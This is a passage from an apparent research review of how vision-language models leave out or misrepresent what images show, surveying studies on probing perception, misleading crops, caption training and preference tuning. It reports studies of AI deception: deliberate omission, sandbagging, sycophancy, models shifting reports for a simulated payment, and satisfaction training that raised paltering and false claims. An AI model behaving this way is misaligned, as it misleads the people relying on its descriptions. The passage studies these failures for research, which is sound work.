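An attention map shows which parts of an image a model attends to, but not what it recognises there. The model might focus on a person's hand because people often hold spoons. When Si and colleagues increased attention to the areas that already had the most, the model answered yes more often, whether or not the object was in the picture. This shows that attention influences the answer, but a model that had recognised nothing could respond the same way.

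Si and colleagues did find that the patches with the most attention tend to cluster together when the object is present and scatter when it is absent. Their correction strengthens the model's response to the area around the centre of those patches. It raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 on yes/no questions from 87.1% to 89.8% when the absent objects were chosen at random, and from 83.6% to 85.8% when they were objects likely to occur in such a scene. This supports the idea that some false denials can be corrected, but they tested only two older models with about 7 billion parameters each. Their caption tests also did not measure how many visible objects the captions left out.

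In *PatchGate*, Ko, Jung and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing whether a model saw what its caption leaves out. They give LLaVA-1.5 a picture with no question or instruction. They then use a technique called the logit lens to convert the model's internal numbers for each of the picture's 576 patches into probabilities for words. An object's score is the highest probability of its name at any patch in the model's later layers. They compare these scores with a caption written by the same model.

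Among objects that the caption did not mention, a visible object scored higher than an absent one 89% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The model therefore often had usable information about the objects it left out, even though no question had suggested them. This is good evidence that the model doesn't omit objects only because it fails to perceive them. It doesn't show whether the model was unsure of the omitted objects or recognized them confidently and still didn't report them, because visible objects could usually outrank absent ones even if the signals for all the omitted objects were weak.

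The method also has a limited vocabulary. For LLaVA-1.5, it covers 1,560 words for objects and scenes, each of which must be a single token, and it leaves out words that are mainly adjectives. It might therefore detect a ceiling without detecting that it is stained.

High scores can also be wrong. Si and colleagues give the example of a model that says there is a sink in a picture of a toilet, which they attribute to the two often appearing together in training data. The same association could produce an internal signal for a sink that isn't there. A low score is also inconclusive, because the model may represent the object in a form that the logit lens cannot decode.

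Vo and colleagues instead trained small classifiers to predict from a model's internal numbers whether it would pass their recognition check. The numbers at the end of the image were the most informative. A trained classifier can find information that the logit lens misses, but it can also find information that the model never uses when writing.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning mentions mould and the caption does not, that is strong evidence that the model detected the mould. If neither mentions it, the reasoning is much weaker evidence of why the caption left it out.

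In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) asked models the colour of a shape and added marks to the picture that pointed to a wrong answer. Without the marks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered all 50 questions in the main comparison correctly. With the marks, it chose the wrong answer in 44 cases, and in 40 of these its explanation did not mention them. The marks evidently affected the answer, so an explanation can leave out something in the picture that mattered.

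When the researchers also added a written hint for the same wrong answer, the model chose that answer in 49 cases. In 35 of these, its explanation mentioned the written hint but not the marks. Rahimiakbar and colleagues note that without separately testing whether the model could identify the marks, they cannot tell whether it failed to perceive them or failed to report them.

Asking a model for fuller reasoning helps it disclose hints but doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. In another comparison, the model was asked to state its visual evidence and acknowledge any hints on 40 scenes with both kinds of hint. The number of wrong answers whose explanation mentioned neither hint fell from six to zero, but the total number of wrong answers that followed the hints stayed at 39.

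### MM-DeceptionBench

In *Debate with Images*, Fang, Hou and colleagues use a model's written reasoning to look for cases in which the model understands a picture but misleads the user about it. Their benchmark, MM-DeceptionBench, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, has 1,013 cases, and more than 95% of its images are real pictures from the web. A response counts as deceptive if it misrepresents how the model interpreted the picture in its reasoning.

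One of the six categories is deliberate omission. In one example, a planner who fully trusts AI asks for advertising copy based on pictures of a beach, and the expected failure is text that praises the beach and ignores the visible pollution. Another case asks for an article promoting a campus music festival, with a picture of a messy venue after a concert. GPT-5's reasoning mentions the mess and includes a plan to highlight other things. The article leaves out the mess, but it also promises rock, pop and folk performances, so it is not a clear example of an accurate but misleading text.

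The table shows how experts labelled 582 responses from five models. Fang and colleagues give these results by category, not by model. The last two columns show how well an automated system, described below, matched the experts.

| Category | Labelled deceptive | Deceptive responses caught | Other responses wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 73 of 103 (71%) | 81% | 47% |
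| Sandbagging (understating ability) | 70 of 98 (71%) | 46% | 25% |
| Bluffing (overstating ability) | 31 of 93 (33%) | 74% | 15% |
| Obfuscation (hiding facts behind complex language) | 74 of 96 (77%) | 85% | 41% |
| Deliberate omission | 83 of 98 (85%) | 93% | 13% |
| Fabrication | 85 of 94 (90%) | 85% | 11% |

The 85% for deliberate omission mainly shows that most of the finished cases worked as intended, not how often models do this in ordinary use. The annotators tried each draft case on ten models, and if none behaved deceptively, they changed the case and tried again. They could add pressure, for example by writing that an article's reach was crucial for the user, or choose a picture that left more room for interpretation.

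The prompts also make the reasoning harder to interpret. Models without built-in reasoning were instructed to write "secret reasoning and strategy" before the answer, so they may describe a hidden strategy because of that instruction. An ordinary caption may come with no reasoning to read.

Fang and colleagues also tested whether models could replace the expert judges. Each model judge received the case, the reasoning and the answer. Agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.30 for GPT-4o, 0.41 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.48 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o was right 61.5% of the time, which is worse than the 71% it would have scored by calling every response deceptive.

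To improve on this, they had models debate each case. Some argued that the response was deceptive and others that it was not, supporting their arguments by marking up the picture, for instance by drawing a box around litter on the beach. A judge then decided. Kappa rose to 0.46 for GPT-4o, 0.50 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.52 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Much of GPT-4o's gain came from the debate itself, since its kappa was already 0.43 when the debaters could not mark up the picture. Gemini also reached 0.52 with just a prompt to think step by step. In a comparison using another model, the full debate cost 5.5 times as much as a single judgement.

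Independent raters, who did not know which model had written a response or how the researchers had designed the case, agreed imperfectly with the original labels (kappa 0.66). The debate did best on deliberate omission, where it caught 77 of 83 deceptive responses, probably because a debater can point to something in the image, such as litter, that the text never mentions. But only 15 responses in this category were not deceptive, so the false alarm rate is uncertain.

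### Paying a model to misreport

In *Read, Then Shade?*, Hasani Balyani (2026) tested whether a motive has the same effect when a model must find a fact in a picture as when the fact is given as text. JANUS could not test this because it supplied every fact as text. In the experiment, a model sees a red circle above a line numbered from 0 to 20 and reports the circle's position to a client, who will move to the reported number. The prompt says that the model's simulated payment will be highest if the client ends up three units to one side of the circle.

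Each model received the same 120 scenes as a picture, as a sentence stating the position, and as both. The table shows how many reports were shifted by exactly the amount that earned the highest payment, and how often the model read the picture correctly when payment wasn't mentioned.

| Model | Text | Both | Picture only | Read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 120 | 120 | 87 | 100% |
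| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 120 | 120 | 115 | 100% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 19 | 21 | 6 | 63% |
| InternVL3 2B | 120 | 120 | 28 | 68% |

All four models followed the payment less often with only the picture, though the difference for Qwen2.5-VL 7B was not statistically significant. Adding the sentence to the picture removed the gap. Gemma and InternVL3 often misread the scenes, so poor perception could explain much of their gap. The Qwen2.5-VL 3B result is more informative because the model could read all 120 scenes and made the three-unit shift correctly in each one when told to, without any mention of payment.

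A model can score low in the picture column by giving other wrong answers, so a low number does not necessarily mean it was more honest. Qwen2.5-VL 3B did not follow the payment in 33 picture reports, of which 20 gave the true position and 13 gave some other wrong number. When the prompt added that the client wanted the true position, both Qwen models and InternVL3 still shifted every text report.

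Qwen2.5-VL 3B followed the payment far more often when it wrote down the circle's position before its report, doing so in 117 of the 120 picture scenes. When it wrote the report first, it still stated the position correctly afterwards in 118 scenes, but it followed the payment in only 55 of those, compared with 94 of the same scenes given as text. The model could therefore read a value correctly and still fail to use it when the report came first.

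Hasani Balyani makes no claim about intent, and the percentages should not be applied to other settings, because the models are small, the scenes are simple drawings, and the results depend heavily on wording. Across five versions of the payment sentence, the number of text reports in which Qwen2.5-VL 3B followed the payment ranged from 7 to 120. The shifted reports also give false numbers, so the experiment is evidence about motive and perception, not about true but misleading descriptions.

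If captions work in a similar way, a model told to attract viewings might leave out defects less consistently when it has to find them in a photograph than when someone lists them. Asking it to list everything in the photograph before writing the caption might lead it to mention the mould when it would otherwise have missed it, but might also help a model that is following the landlord's goal to leave the mould out.

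## Studies of automatic crops and selected images

A crop can mislead even when every pixel in it is unchanged from the original photograph, like the crop of the lower half of the rental room. A rental site might make that crop automatically to fit the photograph into a wide banner. The tenant has no particular reason to suspect that software moved the edges, because every photograph has edges.

*Evidence-Aligned Multimodal On-Policy Self-Distillation for Fine-Grained Visual Understanding* (2026) points out that a crop emphasises what it keeps and removes the surroundings. The surroundings often determine what the visible part means. *Learning to Look Again* (2026) states, "A number needs its unit, a chart mark needs its axis." For example, a crop that removes the bottom of a bar chart can make a small difference between two bars look large.

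A website shows people cropped thumbnails or previews, and a bad crop can mislead them directly because they may see nothing else of the image. A vision-language model may also crop an image to enlarge a small detail before it answers a question. The model usually keeps the full image as well, and the user sees only the answer, so a bad crop does harm only if it makes the answer worse.

### Twitter's automatic crops

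Twitter (now X) used to crop pictures automatically for previews in its feed. In September 2020, users posted examples in which the previews seemed to favour lighter-skinned people over darker-skinned people. Users had also complained that some crops showed women's bodies instead of their heads. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, who worked at Twitter, investigated both complaints in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021).

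The system used a neural network to give each point on a grid over the picture a saliency score, a prediction of how much people would look at that point. The software took the highest-scoring point as the focal point, then trimmed either the width or the height to fit the required shape while keeping that point inside. If the scores on the left and right were almost symmetrical, it cropped around the centre instead.

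To test for bias, the researchers collected photographs of celebrities: 621 of Black women, 1,348 of Black men, 213 of white women and 606 of white men. For each of the six pairs of groups, they joined a random photograph from each group side by side and recorded which one contained the focal point, repeating this 10,000 times. If the model had no preference, the focal point would fall on each group about 50% of the time. When white women were paired with Black men, it fell on the white women 63.5% of the time, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. Overall, the model favoured women over men and, less strongly, white people over Black people.

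The racial preference depended partly on what else was in the picture. When the researchers scored each photograph separately and compared the highest scores, the model still favoured women, but among men it favoured Black men. Yee and colleagues suggest that lighter skin stood out more against the dark backgrounds common in these photographs, though they call this speculative.

A study of automatic cropping found little support for the complaint that crops focus on women's bodies instead of their faces. Among 100 tall photographs of women and 100 of men, the crop missed the head in at most three for each gender, usually because of something like a number on a sports shirt. But the study notes that people who see such a crop don't know this, and may still think it sexualises the woman.

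Another problem was that the software always based the crop on the single highest-scoring point. In a group picture of AI researchers, many points had nearly equal scores, and using the second-highest would have moved the crop from the bottom half of the picture to the top. Everyone who posted that picture would get the same crop, so the same people would be missing from every preview, and viewers could easily get the wrong idea of who was in the group.

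Yee and colleagues argue that automatic cropping could still cause harm even if it kept people from different groups at equal rates. Cropping out one of two people can mean something different in a post about software engineers than in one about criminals, and the model cannot distinguish the two cases. They also question the assumption that every picture has a best crop that software can predict from people's gaze. The researchers measured who stayed in the picture but not what viewers concluded from it.

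In October 2020, Twitter promised to rely less on automatic cropping. It tested a new design on a small group of users in March 2021 and released it to everyone in May. The new design removed the saliency model and did almost no cropping. The company explained that "how to crop an image is a decision best made by people".

### Newer models for crops and thumbnails

Vision-language models can now choose crops too. Searches of research preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that tests whether the crops, thumbnails or key frames these models choose mislead people. The studies they found mostly measure whether a crop is attractive. The searches did not cover news reports or the wider web.

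Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FrameLite*, trained a small model to suggest crops for photographers, and compared its choices with crops that people preferred. The comparison uses a measure of overlap:

Overlap = area that both crops share ÷ area that at least one of them covers

On one set of 500 photographs, a crop passed if it had an overlap of at least 0.85 with any of the five crops people had rated highest. FrameLite's crops passed for 91.4% of the photographs, and those of the next-best vision-language model passed for 83.8%.

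A misleading crop could score very well on this test. The researchers describe cropping as partly a matter of "removing distractions", and a photographer would probably consider a brown stain on the ceiling a distraction. If people prefer the crop without the ceiling, a model gets full marks for removing it.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CROP*, trained a model on 8,000 pairs of crops. Each pair contained the crop of a photograph that experts rated highest and a lower-rated crop of the same photograph. The model learned to favour the higher-rated crop, and it makes its final choice by comparing balance, focus and visual appeal. If mould makes a crop of a room less attractive, this kind of training could teach a model to crop out the mould even when no landlord has asked it to. Dong and colleagues did not test for this.

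Showing several crops might help. Hamara and Freeman (2025) note in *Efficient Multi-Crop Saliency Partitioning for Automatic Image Cropping* that a single crop can lose important content when a picture has several areas of interest, as group photographs often do. Their method, which does not use a vision-language model, divides the picture so that each area gets its own crop. It still relies on saliency, so a small patch of mould might not get its own crop. They present example pictures but no measurements.

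Research on thumbnails has focused on detecting misleading ones. *ThumbnailTruth* (2025) uses 2,843 YouTube videos from eight countries, and *Separating Clicks from Baits* (2026) reports accuracy of up to 93.8% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model. In both, models judge existing thumbnails rather than choose new ones. Like MM-Misleading, *ThumbnailTruth* is evenly split by design between misleading and non-misleading thumbnails, so it doesn't show how common misleading thumbnails are on YouTube. YouTube creators can also upload edited pictures, so a misleading thumbnail may not be an authentic image.

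### Crops that models make for themselves

Vision-language models often shrink large images before processing them, which can destroy small details. Many systems therefore select a region that seems relevant to the user's question, enlarge it, and give it to the model alongside the full image.

Wu, Yu and Latecki (2026), in *InCue*, measured how often the selected region contains the evidence needed for the answer. InCue mainly redirects a model's attention without cropping, but the researchers also used it to choose crops. It finds the area where the model's attention is strong and where a small change would strongly affect the model's uncertainty about the answer.

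The study tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 191 questions about small objects in large photographs. A crop counted as containing the evidence if it included the centre of every object the question was about. The table compares InCue with three earlier methods, using crops with sides half or one-eighth as long as the image's.

| Method | Half-length sides | One-eighth-length sides |
|---|---|---|
| InCue | 83.2% | 53.4% |
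| ViCrop, tuned for this test | 78.0% | 49.2% |
| EGG | 74.9% | 44.5% |
| HiDe | 68.1% | 30.9% |
| ViCrop, default settings | 48.7% | 7.3% |

A randomly placed crop with sides half as long as the image's contained the evidence for 28.2% of the questions. InCue did much better but still missed at least one relevant object for about one in six questions.

A crop that missed the evidence did not always lead to a wrong answer. With the smaller InCue crops, the model answered 71.7% of the questions correctly, although only 53.4% of the crops contained the evidence. Some of the correct answers were probably guesses, because the questions were multiple choice, but the model could also use the full image, unlike a tenant who sees only a thumbnail. InCue was also given the question before it chose the crop, whereas software that makes thumbnails usually has no information about what the viewer wants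 to find out.

A crop that contains the right object can still remove useful context. In *Look Where It Counts*, Tiwari, Naik and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B the full image plus a crop drawn exactly around the relevant object or objects. Accuracy rose from 70.4% to 100% on questions about attributes but fell from 75.0% to 72.4% on questions about relative position. That fall is only two questions out of 76 and could be chance. Crops that the researchers' own method chose from a grid raised accuracy on the position questions to 80.3%, which fits their explanation that a tight crop loses the surroundings.

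An extra crop can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. *LookWise* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model correctly answers that speeding is prohibited in a street scene. After it receives an additional crop of a sign that reads "SLOW DOWN", it answers that slowing down is prohibited. The crop is authentic and relevant, but it gives the words on the sign too much weight. *CropVLM* (2025) reports similar failures with GPT-4.1 nano. These individual examples do not show how often this happens.

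### Selecting images from a longer record

Selecting a few frames from a video can mislead much as cropping a photograph can. *MarKey* (2026) warns that frames can each be relevant but repeat one another, leaving gaps in the evidence. Ten frames from a video tour of the rental room might all show the sofa from different angles and never show the ceiling. *Reason First, Retrieve What Matters* (2026) addresses a related problem by choosing frames that help a model decide between answers that still seem plausible. Both methods select frames for a model's own use, and the model cannot report an event that happens only between those frames. This cause of omission is different from the coherence preference proposed in *NOAH*.

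In *VisualMontage*, Hu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested how far a selection of authentic images could mislead a model. They used 544 false claims, each contradicted by the video that the images came from. In their example, pictures of residents waiting and a rescue boat leaving may suggest that the rescuers abandoned the residents if no picture shows the evacuation in between.

Twelve models judged each claim five times under each condition. The table shows how often they accepted the false claims, averaged over six proprietary models and six open-weight ones.

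| Evidence | Proprietary models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 0.45% | 1.89% |
| Frames from the whole video, in order | 7.61% | 9.01% |
| Frames from the whole video, shuffled | 7.92% | 8.46% |
| Images selected to mislead, some with captions | 61.93% | 68.71% |

Shuffling the frames from the whole video made little difference, so jumbled order alone does not explain the result. The effect was large for every model. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, accepted 1.1% of the false claims after seeing frames from the whole video in order, but 63.75% after seeing the selected images.

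Another model checked that the images were authentic, the captions were accurate, and no single post had too much influence by itself. It approved 92.65% of the sets. If only acceptances based on approved sets count, the rates are still 56.89% and 63.28%. Checking each picture separately would therefore miss most of these cases.

Hu and colleagues selected the images to mislead, so these figures show how easily such a selection misleads models. They do not show how often models select misleading images themselves, or whether people would be misled as easily.

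### A test for misleading crops

A direct test would compare viewers' answers to the same questions about the crop and the full image, and count the answers that reverse. Separate groups should see the crop and the full image, as in other comparisons of readers' impressions. Viewers would answer "yes", "no" or "cannot tell", and the most common answer in each group would count as that group's answer.

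Reversal rate = questions on which the groups give opposite answers ÷ questions that the full-image group answers "yes" or "no"

Loss rate = questions that only the crop group answers "cannot tell" ÷ questions that the full-image group answers "yes" or "no"

A reversed answer suggests a false belief, while a lost answer shows only that the crop left viewers without some information. The table uses made-up answers to apply the test to the lower half of the rental room, which includes the furniture, the floor and the bottom edge of the window.

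| Question | Full photograph | Crop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a sofa? | Yes | Yes | Same |
| Is the floor wooden? | Yes | Yes | Same |
| Is the window large? | Yes | Cannot tell | Lost |
| Is the ceiling stained? | Yes | Cannot tell | Lost |
| Is the room in good condition? | No | Yes | Reversed |
| Could you move in without repairs? | No | Yes | Reversed |

The reversal rate and the loss rate are both 2/6, or 33%. Viewers asked about the room's condition will probably judge from what they can see without noticing that the ceiling is missing, though they can tell it is outside the picture if asked about it directly. A test with questions only about individual objects would find no reversals here, so tests also need general questions, asked before the specific ones.

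Someone who knows the viewer's purpose but has not seen the crop should write the questions. The questions for the second-hand furniture dealer would be about the furniture, and this crop might not reverse any of the answers. A crop of the upper half would serve the tenant better but could lead the dealer to think the room is empty.

Some answers will reverse by chance when opinion is nearly evenly split. Researchers could estimate how many by comparing two groups that both see the full photograph. They should also test randomly placed crops of the same size. If the random crops reverse as many answers, the shape of the banner is probably the problem, and a better choice of crop may not help much.

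Existing collections would be a good starting point because they contain many crops of each photograph, with people's ratings. Researchers could check whether the most attractive crops reverse more answers than the others. If they do, training a model on those ratings could make its crops more misleading as well as more attractive.

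## What training data and preference optimisation do to coverage

A vision-language model learns to describe pictures from existing captions, and developers often tune it afterwards with preference optimisation. Both stages affect what the model leaves out, because it learns from the captions what people usually mention, and the tuning can make it mention less.

### What people leave out of captions

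People who caption pictures tend to omit details that seem too obvious or unimportant to state, a tendency researchers call reporting bias. Kamath and colleagues explain it with Grice's maxims. Someone who sees six cats will usually write "a group of cats", because few readers need the number and counting takes effort. If a cat is to the left of a dog, they will usually write "a cat and a dog", because giving the positions would suggest that they matter.

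To find out how rare such details are, they searched four collections of training text for words about position, counting, negation and time. Some matches were irrelevant (a search for "right of" also found "right of way"), so they checked samples of 100 by hand and adjusted the totals. The table shows the estimated share of texts that contain each kind of detail.

| Training text | Position | Counting | Negation | Time |
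|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B (web captions) | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| COCO (crowdsourced captions) | 3.7% | 10.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 training data | 4.7% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Molmo training data | 2.2% | 16.8% | 3.2% | 0.3% |

For comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of the LAION captions. The COCO figure for time is low partly because annotators were instructed not to describe what might have happened before or after the photograph. GPT-4 wrote much of the LLaVA-1.5 data, so using a model to write training captions does not remove the bias.

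More data of the same kind helps little. Kamath and colleagues compared 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. The versions differed in size and amount of training. Larger versions did no better on questions about position and time, and only slightly better on negation. They improved at counting, but so slowly that reaching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computing. Adding captions translated from other languages lowered the scores on three of the four tests.

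Annotators included the missing details far more often when asked for them. They captioned the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With COCO's original instructions, two captions contained a real negation and two referred to time. With instructions that requested all four kinds of detail, 52 contained a negation and 44 referred to time. Requiring longer captions produced more of the details annotators already tended to give, but not the others.

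Targeted data can also improve a model, at least modestly. Kamath and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-13B further on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting. Its accuracy on counting questions rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after the same amount of ordinary data. These questions test whether the model can count when asked, so the result doesn't show whether it mentions numbers in captions.

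They did not look for defects such as damp. Mould is hardly too obvious to mention, but a caption writer with no particular reader in mind has little reason to look for it, and a landlord has a reason to leave it out. Models may therefore be trained on few captions that mention it. The experiment with annotators suggests that asking directly for signs of damage would produce more of these captions.

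### Why a reward for accuracy can reduce coverage

In direct preference optimisation (DPO), developers train a model on pairs of captions so that the better caption in each pair becomes more probable relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own captions, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring captions more probable. If the preferences or scores depend mainly on avoiding hallucination, the model can do well by naming fewer objects.

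Suppose a caption is scored on precision and names five objects that are certainly in the room. The model is also 80% sure that a dark patch by the window is mould. Without the mould, precision is 1. With it, expected precision is (5 + 0.8)/6, or about 0.97, so the model scores higher by leaving it out, even though a tenant would want to know about an 80% chance of mould. In general, adding an object raises expected precision only if the model's confidence in that object is higher than the caption's expected precision without it.

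Rewarding precision alone can greatly reduce coverage. In *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026) trained InstructBLIP, an older vision-language model, with a reward for low CHAIR per mention, which is the same as high precision. Precision rose from 72.9% to 93.7%, but coverage fell from 71.3% to 20.6%. A reward that combined precision and coverage produced almost the same precision (93.2%) and kept coverage at 70.2%. Each result comes from a single training run, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

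A model's training examples also influence when it stops writing. In *Less is More*, Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024) removed the 20% of examples that most weakened a model's ability to end its text, and hallucinations fell by about 23%. Removing the least harmful examples instead nearly doubled the length of the model's output, although the average length of the training text hardly changed. A lower hallucination rate may therefore mean only that a model stops sooner, before it describes objects it identifies with less confidence.

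### How much of the gain comes from naming fewer objects

Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, measured how much of the improvement from preference optimisation the original model could achieve just by stopping earlier. The study uses four public versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, each tuned on preferences from a different source. RLAIF-V learned from other AI models' feedback, CHAIR-DPO from CHAIR scores, and CSR from its own ratings, adjusted by a model that compares images with text. HA-DPO learned to avoid captions into which its developers had inserted hallucinations.

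Each model described 500 COCO photographs in detail. The hallucination rate in the table is CHAIR per mention.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Coverage | Words per caption | Object types per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (base) | 14.39% | 80.5% | 89.7 | 3.2 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.39% | 68.4% | 93.4 | 2.2 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.90% | 65.1% | 77.6 | 2.1 |
| CSR | 5.49% | 66.0% | 75.1 | 2.2 |
| HA-DPO | 12.07% | 76.2% | 83.5 | 2.8 |

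All four tuned versions hallucinated less than the base model but also covered fewer of the objects in the photographs. When Lee combined precision and coverage in a harmonic mean, counting each type of object once per caption, none of the four did significantly better than the base model.

A model ends its output by producing a special end-of-text token. The test of early stopping adds a fixed amount, or bias, to this token's score at every step, which makes the model stop sooner. The models in this study always chose the highest-scoring token, so a positive bias only cuts the original caption short. One run of the base model is therefore enough to calculate the result for every positive bias.

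Lee chose the bias that brought the base model's coverage down to that of each tuned model, then compared their hallucination rates:

Raw gain = base model's rate − tuned model's rate

Gain at equal coverage = rate of the base model stopped early − tuned model's rate

Stopping share *s* = 1 − (gain at equal coverage ÷ raw gain)

CHAIR-DPO's raw gain is 14.39 − 3.90 = 10.49 percentage points. When the base model stops early enough to match CHAIR-DPO's coverage of about 65%, its hallucination rate falls to about 6.3%. The gain at equal coverage is therefore only 2.39 points, so stopping early, with no further training, reproduces 77% of the improvement (*s* = 1 − 2.39/10.49 = 0.77).

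The stopping share was 61% for RLAIF-V and 86% for CSR. On a second set of 500 COCO photographs, it was 58% for RLAIF-V, 61% for CHAIR-DPO and 74% for CSR. HA-DPO's raw gain was too small to give a reliable share.

Early stopping cannot explain the rest of the gain, which was between 1.3 and 5.0 points for these three models and largest for RLAIF-V. In a separate test, Lee measured the probability each model assigned to the object words in the base model's captions. Only RLAIF-V strongly favoured real objects over hallucinated ones in a way that depended on being given the right picture. On AMBER, the benchmark with a broader list of objects, RLAIF-V lost less than two points of coverage and its stopping share was only 20%. The share was 64% for CHAIR-DPO and 103% for CSR, which means that stopping early did slightly better than CSR's training.

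A comparison at equal length would have hidden most of this. The tuned models' captions are nearly as long as the base model's, and RLAIF-V's are longer, so matching their length barely shortens the base captions. Stopping the base captions early to match length reproduced none of RLAIF-V's gain, 14% of CHAIR-DPO's and 22% of CSR's. Because the tuned models' captions name fewer kinds of object without being much shorter, readers could find it harder to suspect an omission.

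The stopping share shows only what early stopping could achieve, and the models' long captions suggest that they did not just learn to stop early. Lee also left out a fifth tuned model, POVID, because it did not lower coverage. POVID lowered hallucination on COCO by only 0.72 points. The four models therefore show that preference optimisation can reduce coverage, but not how often it does.

### Trying to recover the lost objects

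To test whether the tuned models had merely learned to stop too soon, Lee made them continue by lowering the score of the end-of-text token. RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR recovered only 2%, 9% and 4% of their lost coverage on COCO before too many captions hit the length limit. At least 94% of the object mentions they added were repeats. For example, one caption gained a sentence about a couple enjoying a lovely moment with a cake it had already mentioned.

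The base model's caption of the same photograph was a better source, since it named nearly half of the objects that these three models missed. Lee's repair finds the objects that only the base model named. It keeps those the base model was most confident about, measured by the probability it gave to the first token of the object's name, and adds a sentence for each to the tuned model's caption, in the form "There is also a clock in the image."

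On the second set of photographs, the repair brought all three models' coverage within one percentage point of the base model's 80.1%. CHAIR-DPO's coverage rose from 64.6% to 79.5%, but its hallucination rate, counting each type of object once per caption, also rose from 7.6% to 25.0%, close to the base model's 26.9%. RLAIF-V kept more of its advantage over the base model, with a hallucination rate of 21.6% after the repair.

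Only 41% to 45% of the added objects were in the photographs. Selecting candidates by confidence was only slightly better than choosing them at random, since about 40% of all the candidates were correct. The repair could restore a lamp to the caption of the rental room, but it could restore the mould only if the base model had named it and the program recognised the word. If its additions were no more accurate for defects than for ordinary objects, more than half of its warnings would be false.

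### Results on newer models

LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, and newer models start with better vision and different training. *Beyond Saying Less* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test on a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was tuned in several ways. It combines accuracy and coverage into one score, the harmonic mean of coverage and 1 minus the hallucination rate.

DPO raised the combined score slightly, from 73.2 to 74.8 on COCO and from 76.5 to 77.7 on AMBER. But GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that favours captions scoring above the average for the same picture, lowered it to 66.5 on COCO and 69.9 on AMBER. A variant called DAPO lowered it to 51.8 and 61.1.

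Because these scores depend on fixed lists of objects, Long and colleagues also had a language model count the separate facts in each detailed caption. The average fell from 41.6 for the original model to 31.7 after GRPO and 24.3 after DAPO, though the remaining facts were more accurate.

They blame two features of the training. GRPO and its variants usually give the whole caption one score, so a single hallucination counts against every correct statement in it. The object labels are also incomplete, so correctly mentioning an unlabelled object earns no reward. In one run that penalised only hallucination, the hallucination rate fell to 4% and coverage dropped sharply. In another run that also rewarded coverage, coverage rose but the hallucination rate increased to 17%. Nguyen and colleagues got a much better result from a similar combined reward, so the choice of model and training details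 evidently matter too. Long and colleagues avoided the drop in coverage by scoring each part of a caption separately. Their method also worked on the newer Qwen3-VL, but they did not test whether ordinary GRPO reduces coverage on that model.

Tuning can also make follow-up questions less useful. After DPO, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on AMBER's questions about images fell from 83.9% to 71.8%, even though its captions had improved. Lee similarly found that RLAIF-V was 82.8% accurate on one set of yes/no questions about whether an object was in a photograph, compared with 88.4% for the base model. RLAIF-V said yes less often, and the base model had almost the same accuracy as RLAIF-V when adjusted to say yes equally rarely. A tenant who asks such a model about mould may be more likely to get a false "no".

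Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B are small models with public parameters. Outsiders usually can't run Lee's test on the largest commercial models because they can't compare those models before and after tuning.

### Training on user satisfaction

Preference optimisation can also reward qualities other than accuracy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's replies, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of reply they liked. If they rate a reply before they find out whether it was good advice, they may give a high rating to one that is more pleasant because it leaves something out.

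Liang and colleagues tested this with two text-only models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. In their main experiment, each model acted as a shopping assistant in 1,200 scenarios, such as helping a customer choose between three televisions. The customer saw only the prices, while the assistant had a full or partial list of features. The researchers compared each model's replies before and after training it for user satisfaction. Another language model, o3-mini, judged whether each reply contained paltering (misleading with true statements).

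After training, more than 80% of replies received the highest satisfaction rating, but the rate of paltering rose by 57.8% (apparently percentage points). In two other tests, it rose by only 7.9% across 2,400 scenarios with assistants such as financial advisers and car sellers, and by 4.1% on political questions. The larger increase may therefore be specific to the shopping task, which resembles the one used for training.

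Paltering also became more harmful after training. Liang and colleagues estimated how much paltering in a reply reduced their score for how well a purchase served the customer, holding three other kinds of misleading language constant. The effect grew from −0.49 before training to −0.89 after. Paltering then did more harm than unsupported claims, whose effect barely changed.

The training also produced plain falsehoods. When a product lacked the feature the customer wanted, the share of Llama 3 8B's responses claiming that it had the feature rose from 11.8% before training to 67.9% afterwards. The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that it had become less committed to reporting the facts, without becoming much more confused about them.

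The paltering rates are uncertain because people disagreed widely about which replies were misleading. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge matched the majority view in 70% to 90% of cases. The comparison of replies before and after training is more trustworthy than either rate alone because the same judge assessed both sets, although a more enthusiastic style could have influenced the result.

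One of their examples, from a model they did not train, resembles the rental room example. A property adviser's instructions describe a flat with little natural light and no amenities. The adviser mentions both drawbacks, but calls the lack of light common in cities and easy to improve with lamps. It also praises the flat's closeness to public transport, which isn't in the instructions. Like many of the summaries in JANUS, the reply includes the bad news but softens it.

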